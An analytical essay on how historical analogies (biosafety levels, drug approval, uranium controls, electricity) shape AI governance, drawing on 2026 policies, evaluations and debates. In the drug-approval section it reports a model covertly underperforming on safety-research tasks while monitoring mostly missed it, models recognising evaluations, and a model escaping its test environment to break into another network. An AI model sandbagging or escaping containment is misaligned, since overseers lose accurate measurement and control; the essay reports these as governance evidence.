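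Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company kept its ASL-3 safeguards but no longer sets out stricter levels above them. It dropped ASL-4, which it had never clearly defined, and its commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind. Protection against theft by governments became a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It now considers specifying safeguards for abilities that no model has yet "overly rigid". It also argued that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals, and that the old levels gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached the next level. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first but came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still object that Anthropic largely evaluates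 its own work.

In place of the ladder, Anthropic publishes safety goals and regular reports on risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is organised as an argument with numbered claims, including one that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. This is closer to the nuclear-power approach of making the developer argue that a system is safe than to a laboratory's list of required equipment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target. The policy itself keeps changing, and Anthropic (2026) lists three more versions by the end of May, one of which clarified that the company remains free to pause if it wants to.

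The borrowed scheme had spread by then. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks and report that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A legislator can adopt the idea of requiring particular safeguards when an AI system reaches a given level of ability without thinking about microbes, much as British officials could follow a flu plan in 2020 without comparing COVID-19 with flu.

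### Scientists who restrain themselves

AI researchers have also imitated Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a meeting at the same conference centre, where participants agreed on 23 "Asilomar AI Principles". In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, much as Paul Berg's group had asked biologists in 1974 to postpone certain experiments. Biologists complied with the 1974 request, but the leading AI companies did not pause their training.

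Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI companies were right not to slow down in 2023. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and that slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he believed that the newest models were worth studying and that companies should slow down enough to do so.

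Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not offer to stop work themselves, and they sought outside help to make restraint possible, which Berg's group had not needed.

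In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should be trusted to police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public. Sheldon Krimsky had made a milder version of this complaint about Asilomar, where the people who wanted to do the research also chose who would discuss its risks.

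### Aircraft, drugs and toys

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in a 2017 article, and in May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Both men wanted companies to have to satisfy a regulator before releasing a dangerous product, as drug companies do.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that "the best analogy, at least at the current stage" is to cars, aircraft or drugs, because these are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if they are badly designed. He therefore wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block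 a model that failed.

In the same essay, Amodei complains that drug regulators typically take seven or eight years to approve a new medicine, and asks them to move faster once AI starts to produce better ones. He wanted AI regulators to have a drug regulator's power to stop a release, but presumably not to take as long, since many generations of models would come out in that time.

He also said he would give up the analogy if the most powerful systems came to look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", in which case governments may need harsher measures. Few people who use an analogy name a condition for replacing it. But he didn't specify what evidence would show that the condition had been met, so it is less specific than the stopping rule Russell Alexander wanted for swine flu.

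The European Union based its AI Act, which became law in 2024, on ordinary product safety rules. The maker of a high-risk system must check that the system meets set requirements and attach a CE mark, as the makers of toys and lifts do. Maas warns that people who think of AI as a product may overlook risks that arise while a company is still developing it, as well as damage to fundamental rights that doesn't look like harm to a consumer.

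Product law also includes liability, which lets injured people sue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed every safety rule. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that the threat of lawsuits alone would not make the companies careful.

### The internet and electricity

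Opponents of licensing often compare AI with the early internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration decided that private companies should lead the development of online commerce and that governments should avoid unnecessary restrictions. Former senator Phil Gramm and Senator Ted Cruz credited that approach for the success of American internet companies in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024, and argued for treating AI the same way. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years without passing federal rules to replace the state ones. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1.

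Amodei thinks experience with the internet and telecommunications has also misled people about foreign policy, by leading them to see new technology as something to export as widely as possible. But he expects AI to determine which countries are militarily strong, as nuclear weapons did. He wants democracies to share chips with one another and deny them to their adversaries.

The most developed case for treating AI like earlier civilian technologies is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They call a technology normal if people and institutions decide how fast it changes the world, so even electricity and the internet count as normal. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor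 expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, however quickly the models improve.

They conclude that governments should focus on making society more resilient to misuse and accidents. The nuclear analogy suggests keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which they oppose because it would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few companies' safeguards. Their essay forecasts adoption as well as drawing an analogy, so people can compare the forecast with what happens.

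### The pacing debate

The main statement in *Pacing the Frontier* contains no historical comparison, but some signatories added their own. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Will Yager of Anthropic wrote that AI, like splitting the atom, could bring immense benefit or immense risk. Laura Weidinger of Google argued that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should introduce it deliberately. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same analogy to argue against special controls on AI.

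In November, Amodei turned the general request into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the whole field. In September, he had justified the inside evaluators with a precedent from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Under the main speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. He still opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

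"Pacing" and "speed limit" are metaphors too, and they make slowing down sound obviously safer. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) instead describes a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, slowing to 50 won't save the passengers, so the driver needs to stop. After Anthropic promised to try a waiting period of only 14 days, Häggström changed the reduced speed from 50 to 85.

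Both metaphors depend on what people can learn while the car is moving. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the danger, which is like the fog lifting as the car slows down. In Häggström's version, the fog stays just as thick. They disagree about what safety research can achieve, and neither metaphor provides evidence on that question.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, rejects the premise. In September he told CBS that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he considers safety the developers' responsibility. After the November essay, he called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry has shaped the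 rules to suit itself, usually by making it harder for new competitors to enter.

The first phrase puts AI in the familiar category of false alarms and the second in that of self-serving regulation, though neither names a source case. American aviation, which Amodei uses as a model, has an example of self-serving regulation. From 1938 to 1978 a separate agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled routes and fares and let no new company become a major national airline. Aviation therefore provides precedents for both strict safety tests and Sacks's worry about who benefits.

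### Which comparisons steered anything?

Historians of the Vietnam War could read the note in which Lyndon Johnson compared giving in with Munich. Researchers studying AI governance so far have little except essays, testimony and published policies, all written for an audience. They are left with the other two checks, which are to consider rival explanations and to look at people who had the same facts but a different analogy.

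The EU's AI Act is probably the best evidence that an analogy steered AI policy. Interests and public worry can explain why Europe wanted a law, but not why software should carry the same CE mark as a toy. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, sorted AI systems largely by their intended purpose, as product rules do. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose, and legislators had to add such rules later. However, few people used these models in 2021, so a different kind of law might have left them out too. The EU's power to regulate also rests largely on its single market, which made product law the obvious tool. The Commission may have been following a precedent without believing that AI is much like the other products such law covers.

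The comparison with laboratory biosafety shaped the form of Anthropic's policy. ASL-1 is good evidence of this, because it covers systems such as chess programs, and a company that builds large language models doesn't need a rule for those. The level makes sense mainly as a counterpart to Biosafety Level 1, which covers microbes that don't make healthy people ill. But the comparison doesn't explain why Anthropic made commitments at all, and the company still dropped the higher levels when they became inconvenient.

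Analogy can't explain the timing of Amodei's call for an FAA-style regulator, though it seems to have shaped his argument, since he gives the analogy and then writes that he "therefore" wants such rules. He had already compared AI with cars and aircraft in July 2023, when he asked the Senate for safety tests before release. Yet in 2025, Anthropic was supporting laws that required companies only to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. The company's immediate priorities had changed while the analogy stayed the same. Amodei gives a better explanation himself, that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown in 2026 that AI could threaten computer security on a national scale.

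The comparison between chips and uranium probably came too late to cause the main American controls on chip exports to China. The United States imposed them in October 2022 under existing laws on goods with military uses, more than a year before Sastry and colleagues published their analysis. Others may have made the comparison earlier in private, but the public evidence suggests that people have used it more to justify and extend the controls than to start them.

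The July letter is the clearest example of analogies serving as decoration, without shaping what people asked for. Its signatories included people who compared AI to a chain reaction, people who compared it to electricity and people who offered no comparison. If their views had depended on their analogies, we would expect some disagreement about the remedy. However, people can sign a broad statement without agreeing on much, and these signatories might still disagree about a detailed law.

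### Are the comparisons worth making?

Critics of the nuclear analogy argue that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow kind of military equipment, whereas people use AI throughout the economy. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes quickly and is hard to detect. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the nuclear case is still useful, because most researchers don't use it as a template. They use it for vocabulary, for warnings and to widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss.

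Borrowed terms can lead to new ideas. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues combined theories of nuclear arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety can sometimes increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. But borrowed terms also bring assumptions. Hatz reports that scholars generally reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is not a single weapon, yet the term remains common in public debate.

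Hatz's main example of a warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This is sensible advice, but it depends on more similarity between the two cases than Hatz suggests. The warning applies to AI only if a rival again fears permanent disadvantage, which is what caused the earlier failure.

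Analogies need the least similarity when they are used to widen the range of options. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed giving up national control of the most powerful weapon ever made. Those proposals failed, but they show that a shock can make extreme proposals respectable for a while.

The review can't show how often the nuclear comparison misleads people, because Hatz included only works that used the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI. If a researcher studied the case and found no useful lessons for AI, their work would probably not be among the 43 she reviewed. She shows convincingly how people who use the comparison benefit from it, but not whether it improves policy.

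Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, made a broader objection in *Against Most, but Not All, AI Risk Analogies* (2024). He focused on analogies for how AI will behave, such as comparing it to an alien species or to human evolution. He argued that people often use these analogies in place of an argument, without stating which features are supposed to match or why. Someone who expects the opposite behavior can just as easily compare AI to a child whom people raise to share their values.

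Barnett allows analogies for explaining an unfamiliar idea. He also allows them as evidence if the person using them looks for all the relevant cases, not only those that support a conclusion. Green and Armstrong asked something similar of their experts. The standard is demanding, and the nuclear comparison alone would probably not meet it. But Barnett and Hatz disagree less than their titles suggest, because he mostly criticises predictions about AI and she mostly defends ways of thinking about institutions. A person could accept his argument that we can learn little from evolution about how AI will behave and still want to know why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

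Maas is more permissive, writing that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be true of the metaphor itself, but the beliefs people carry over from it can still be wrong, and policy depends on those beliefs.

Barnett would prefer people to reason from detailed models of AI itself, and one reply to Amodei does this. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while governments negotiate an international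 deal.

Lifland acknowledges that these estimates are very uncertain, and the model behind them could be badly wrong. But they put a figure on how much time a particular rule would gain, which the analogy of the car in the fog does not. They don't show whether two months would be enough to make AI safer, or whether China would agree to a deal. Researchers have little evidence on the second question except earlier negotiations between rivals.

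## Putting four AI analogies to the tests

This section compares AI governance with controlling uranium, grading laboratories, testing drugs and letting electricity spread at its own pace. Each approach worked because of a different feature, so one comparison can fail for AI while another holds. Most of the evidence on AI comes from 2025 and 2026 and goes out of date quickly.

### Chips as fissile material

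The nuclear analogy implies that a government that controls advanced chips also controls who can have dangerous AI. Controlling nuclear material limits weapons directly, because every bomb needs its own supply of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large plant. President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, although dozens had the ability. Control of the material explains only part of this restraint, because treaties and alliances also held countries back.

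Training a leading AI model does take a scarce material, since it needs huge numbers of advanced chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

The comparison stops holding once someone has trained the model. Some developers publish *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, while others keep their models *closed* and sell access over the internet. A downloaded model still needs chips to run, but ordinary ones may be enough. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. Vermeer thinks nuclear-style governance could suit AI that takes substantial resources both to acquire and to use. Only whoever trains an open-weight model needs substantial resources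 to acquire it, because everyone else can download it.

If chips worked like uranium, China's chip shortage should have kept its developers, who make the best open-weight models, far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on what the tests measure. Britain's AI Security Institute tested skills needed for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry also tested such skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* instead compares scores on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

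| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cyberattack skills, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyberattack skills, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions (same source) | 8 to 10 months |

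The private benchmarks may show a longer lag because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. So three months probably underestimates the real gap. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found one leading Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

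Even a ten-month lag, though, is a different kind of protection from the one that has kept most countries without a nuclear bomb for 80 years. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2 and a model that trails by months. It turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but users had not yet received into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

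Developers can also gain ability without a matching supply of chips. In distillation, which has no counterpart in uranium enrichment, they train a model on the answers of a stronger one, and so benefit from chips that somebody else paid for. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several. Another route is *post-training*, or training a finished base model further. Noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the model's developer, Z.ai, as saying that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement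 came from post-training. Post-training takes chips too, but Z.ai did not have to train a new base model.

Defenders of chip controls can reply that the controls were meant to gain time. AISI describes the lag as a period in which people who protect computer systems can prepare, before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The number of chips a country has also limits how many copies of a model it can run and how many experiments its researchers can do, and a lag in months measures neither. These are good reasons to expect chip controls to slow a rival state, but weaker reasons to expect them to stop criminals, who may need only one copy.

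The nuclear comparison therefore does badly on verification, since an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre still doesn't know what they are computing or whether the model has been copied elsewhere. It does better on racing between states, which doesn't depend on how the material behaves. Hatz cites Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that rivals in AI would also stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research after a breakthrough. The lags in the table fit that prediction well. Hatz also cites Jeffrey Ding's finding that countries shared complex nuclear safety technology only where they trusted each other, because sharing it could expose secrets. American and Chinese AI companies would face the same difficulty even if chips had nothing in common with uranium.

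The claim that a shortage of chips keeps AI ability scarce would look much weaker if Raschka's lag fell below 30 days by 3 December 2027 while China still had only about a tenth of the world's computing power. A lag of more than a year would be evidence that the shortage had begun to matter more.

### AI safety levels as biosafety levels

A laboratory can choose precautions for a familiar microbe because biologists have already graded its risk, mostly from the illnesses it has caused, and the grade rarely changes. Companies that use safety levels for AI assume they can grade a model in much the same way and then match the safeguards to the grade.

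A new model has no medical history, so companies have to rely on tests, and models are becoming too capable for those tests to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. If a safety level had begun at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had reached it. METR has since added longer tasks, but in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn that abilities are getting harder to measure.

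A model's grade can also change over time. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had "emergent cyber capabilities", although its base model was the same as before. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report on AI cyberattacks by the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that the danger comes from the whole system, including the model's tools and its freedom to act, and that testing a model alone understates it. The same weights could need stricter safeguards within months because someone had found a better way to use them.

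Biosafety officers grade the work as well as the microbe, so a procedure that sprays fine droplets requires more precautions than one that doesn't. The 1976 guidelines likewise classified both experiments and organisms. An AI company could grade a model together with its tools, and regrade them whenever either changed, which would fix much of what is wrong with the comparison.

Grading would not help with release, which the 1976 guidelines banned outright. Laboratories don't sell customers ongoing access to their most dangerous microbes, but AI companies grade models because they want to sell access to them. Grades also don't restrain developers who ignore them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology.

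The comparison is most useful while a company is still experimenting with a model before release. Booz Allen describes an incident in July 2026 in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's network. Microbiologists learned long ago to secure the lab before starting an experiment, and AI companies can do the same without deciding whether a model resembles a virus.

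Fixed levels would be hard to defend if, by 30 June 2027, outside testers had found two models that crossed a danger threshold after release when the only changes were better tools or more post-training. The revised version, in which companies grade the whole system, would be supported if companies routinely caught such changes themselves and tightened their safeguards in time.

### Model release as drug approval

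A drug trial is useful because it predicts what will happen after the drug goes on sale. The pill is the same chemical in the trial and in the pharmacy, and it can't detect whether it is being tested.

An AI model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. The best models told them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. OpenAI (2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as making AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when it was described as safety research. It did not disclose the difference, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. The results show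 that the wording of a task can lower a model's score, though these tasks did not test dangerous abilities. A regulator trying to measure the most a model can do might therefore get a result that is too low.

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is in practice. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real work from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Drug regulators have decades of records for comparing trials with outcomes, while AI testers have only a few years' worth.

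Even good drug trials miss rare harms. Flu vaccination in 1976 caused perhaps one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people. A trial would have needed about 300,000 people for a 95 per cent chance of including one such case. Drug regulators therefore keep monitoring products for harms after approving them. An AI company can test a model millions of times, which no drug company can do with a pill, but only in situations that its testers think of, so it would also need to keep monitoring the model after release.

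A company can see how people use its closed model, add safeguards and withdraw it. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. A drug regulator can order a bad batch off the shelves, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A regulator would therefore have to make the right decision about an open-weight model the first time.

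Supporters of drug-style review have a strong reply to the complaint that outsiders can't examine AI companies properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a review for which Anthropic gave METR a high level of access. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but readers could not check those conclusions. Drug companies also have trade secrets, which regulators read without publishing. A law could give an agency the access that METR had to negotiate, along with the power to stop a release.

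Tests before release have already changed at least one company's plans. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes how OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and a less careful company could have ignored the same results. AISI's tests found unusually large jumps in hacking ability in two models in April 2026, so testers can notice big changes even if they can't measure them precisely.

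A regulator of closed models would have to work much faster than drug regulators do. If a review took longer than open-weight models take to catch up, people might be able to download an equivalent model before the regulator had decided. For hacking skills, that lag is roughly four to seven months. A six-week review would leave defenders most of that time to prepare, while a seven-year review would be pointless. Independent examination, the power to refuse approval and monitoring after release all carry over from drugs to closed models, but long trials and the assumption that a mistake can be recalled do not.

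Outside testers may check a model for an ability, not find it and clear the model, and users may then carry out a serious attack with that ability. One such case would not discredit the approach, since drug regulators also approve products that they later withdraw. But two cases by 31 December 2027 would suggest that the tests do not predict enough to support a licence.

### AI as an ordinary technology

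People who compare AI with electricity expect it to change organisations slowly enough that governments need few special controls on the strongest models.

Figures on output and jobs mostly support them. AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in non-farm businesses had grown 2.1 per cent in a year, at the low end of its recent range. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, puts call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, a real but modest fall for work that chatbots seem well suited to. Mantell and Stewart (2026),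 in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI tried six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work and concluded that they could not yet automate the organisation.

The models themselves have improved at a very different pace. Kinniment and colleagues find that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. In January 2026, when the best measured model stood at about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for a new model was about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the prediction much too conservative.

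These two sets of figures are compatible, because METR's time horizons come from tasks with answers that testers can check, and much paid work has no such answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the METR-based time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

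This is probably the best evidence for the ordinary-technology view, but a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it could close in 18 months at METR's rate. The disagreement is therefore more about how fast AI's performance on messy work is growing than about what AI can do now. Naam argues that this performance is growing far more slowly than METR's trend, but the OpenAI figures cover only June to October 2026, and Anthropic has not published comparable ones.

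AI companies are also unlike the factory owners who took decades to benefit from electric motors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times is plausible. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown, a company will have AI that can do better research on its own than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

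Attackers don't have to wait for institutions either, since a criminal only needs software that works. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a rush of critical security flaws that became known in October 2026.

Lambert also gives the best defence of the ordinary-technology view. Emergency teams were strained, but more people and money were going into repairs, which Lambert thought looked like "the system working". Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users, so organisations have to strengthen their defences. The agencies recommend resilience because dangerous abilities are spreading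 fast. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar recommendation for the opposite reason, that they expect AI to spread slowly.

So the advice to build resilience is sound even if the forecast behind it is wrong. The argument that special controls can wait is weaker, because it relies on delays that affect hospitals and insurance companies much more than AI laboratories or criminals.

The slow forecast will look worse if, by the end of 2027, American output per hour has grown by more than 4 per cent over the year, about twice the latest rate, or if the automated researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect has arrived. If neither has happened, their forecast will have failed and the comparison with electricity will look better than it does now.

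### A one-page record

An agency could write down the results of such tests before it adopts an analogy. It should use a separate page for each purpose, because chip controls might slow a rival state's research but fail to stop a criminal. The example below is for an agency that wants chip controls to give defenders a head start over criminals.

The rival to the uranium analogy is encryption software, which Vermeer also considers. For much of the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, but programmers abroad could copy it or write their own. We would expect dangerous abilities to stay with whoever owns the chips if AI is like uranium, but to soon reach anyone who wants them if it is like encryption.

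| Field | Entry for December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Give defenders at least three months to prepare before criminals can use the hacking abilities of the best closed models |
| Source case | Control of highly enriched uranium and plutonium |
| Feature relied on | Nobody can have the dangerous product without a large supply of a scarce material |
| Evidence that AI shares it | Strong for training a leading model; weak for running a copy of one |
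| Main disanalogy | People can copy a trained model, and developers can learn from a rival's model by distillation |
| Rival analogy | Encryption software, which spread despite export controls |
| Observation that would separate them | Whether the lag in hacking skills, now about four to seven months, grows or shrinks while chips remain scarce |
| Stopping rule | If two tests in a row before 1 December 2027 find a lag of less than three months, stop relying on chip controls for this purpose and move the money to repairing vulnerable software |
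| Review date | 1 June 2027, whatever the tests have found |

The review comes after six months because the lag is about that long, and a yearly review could miss the whole period in which defenders were supposed to prepare. The agency would also have to name an official who must respond to the review, and arrange now for someone to run the tests.
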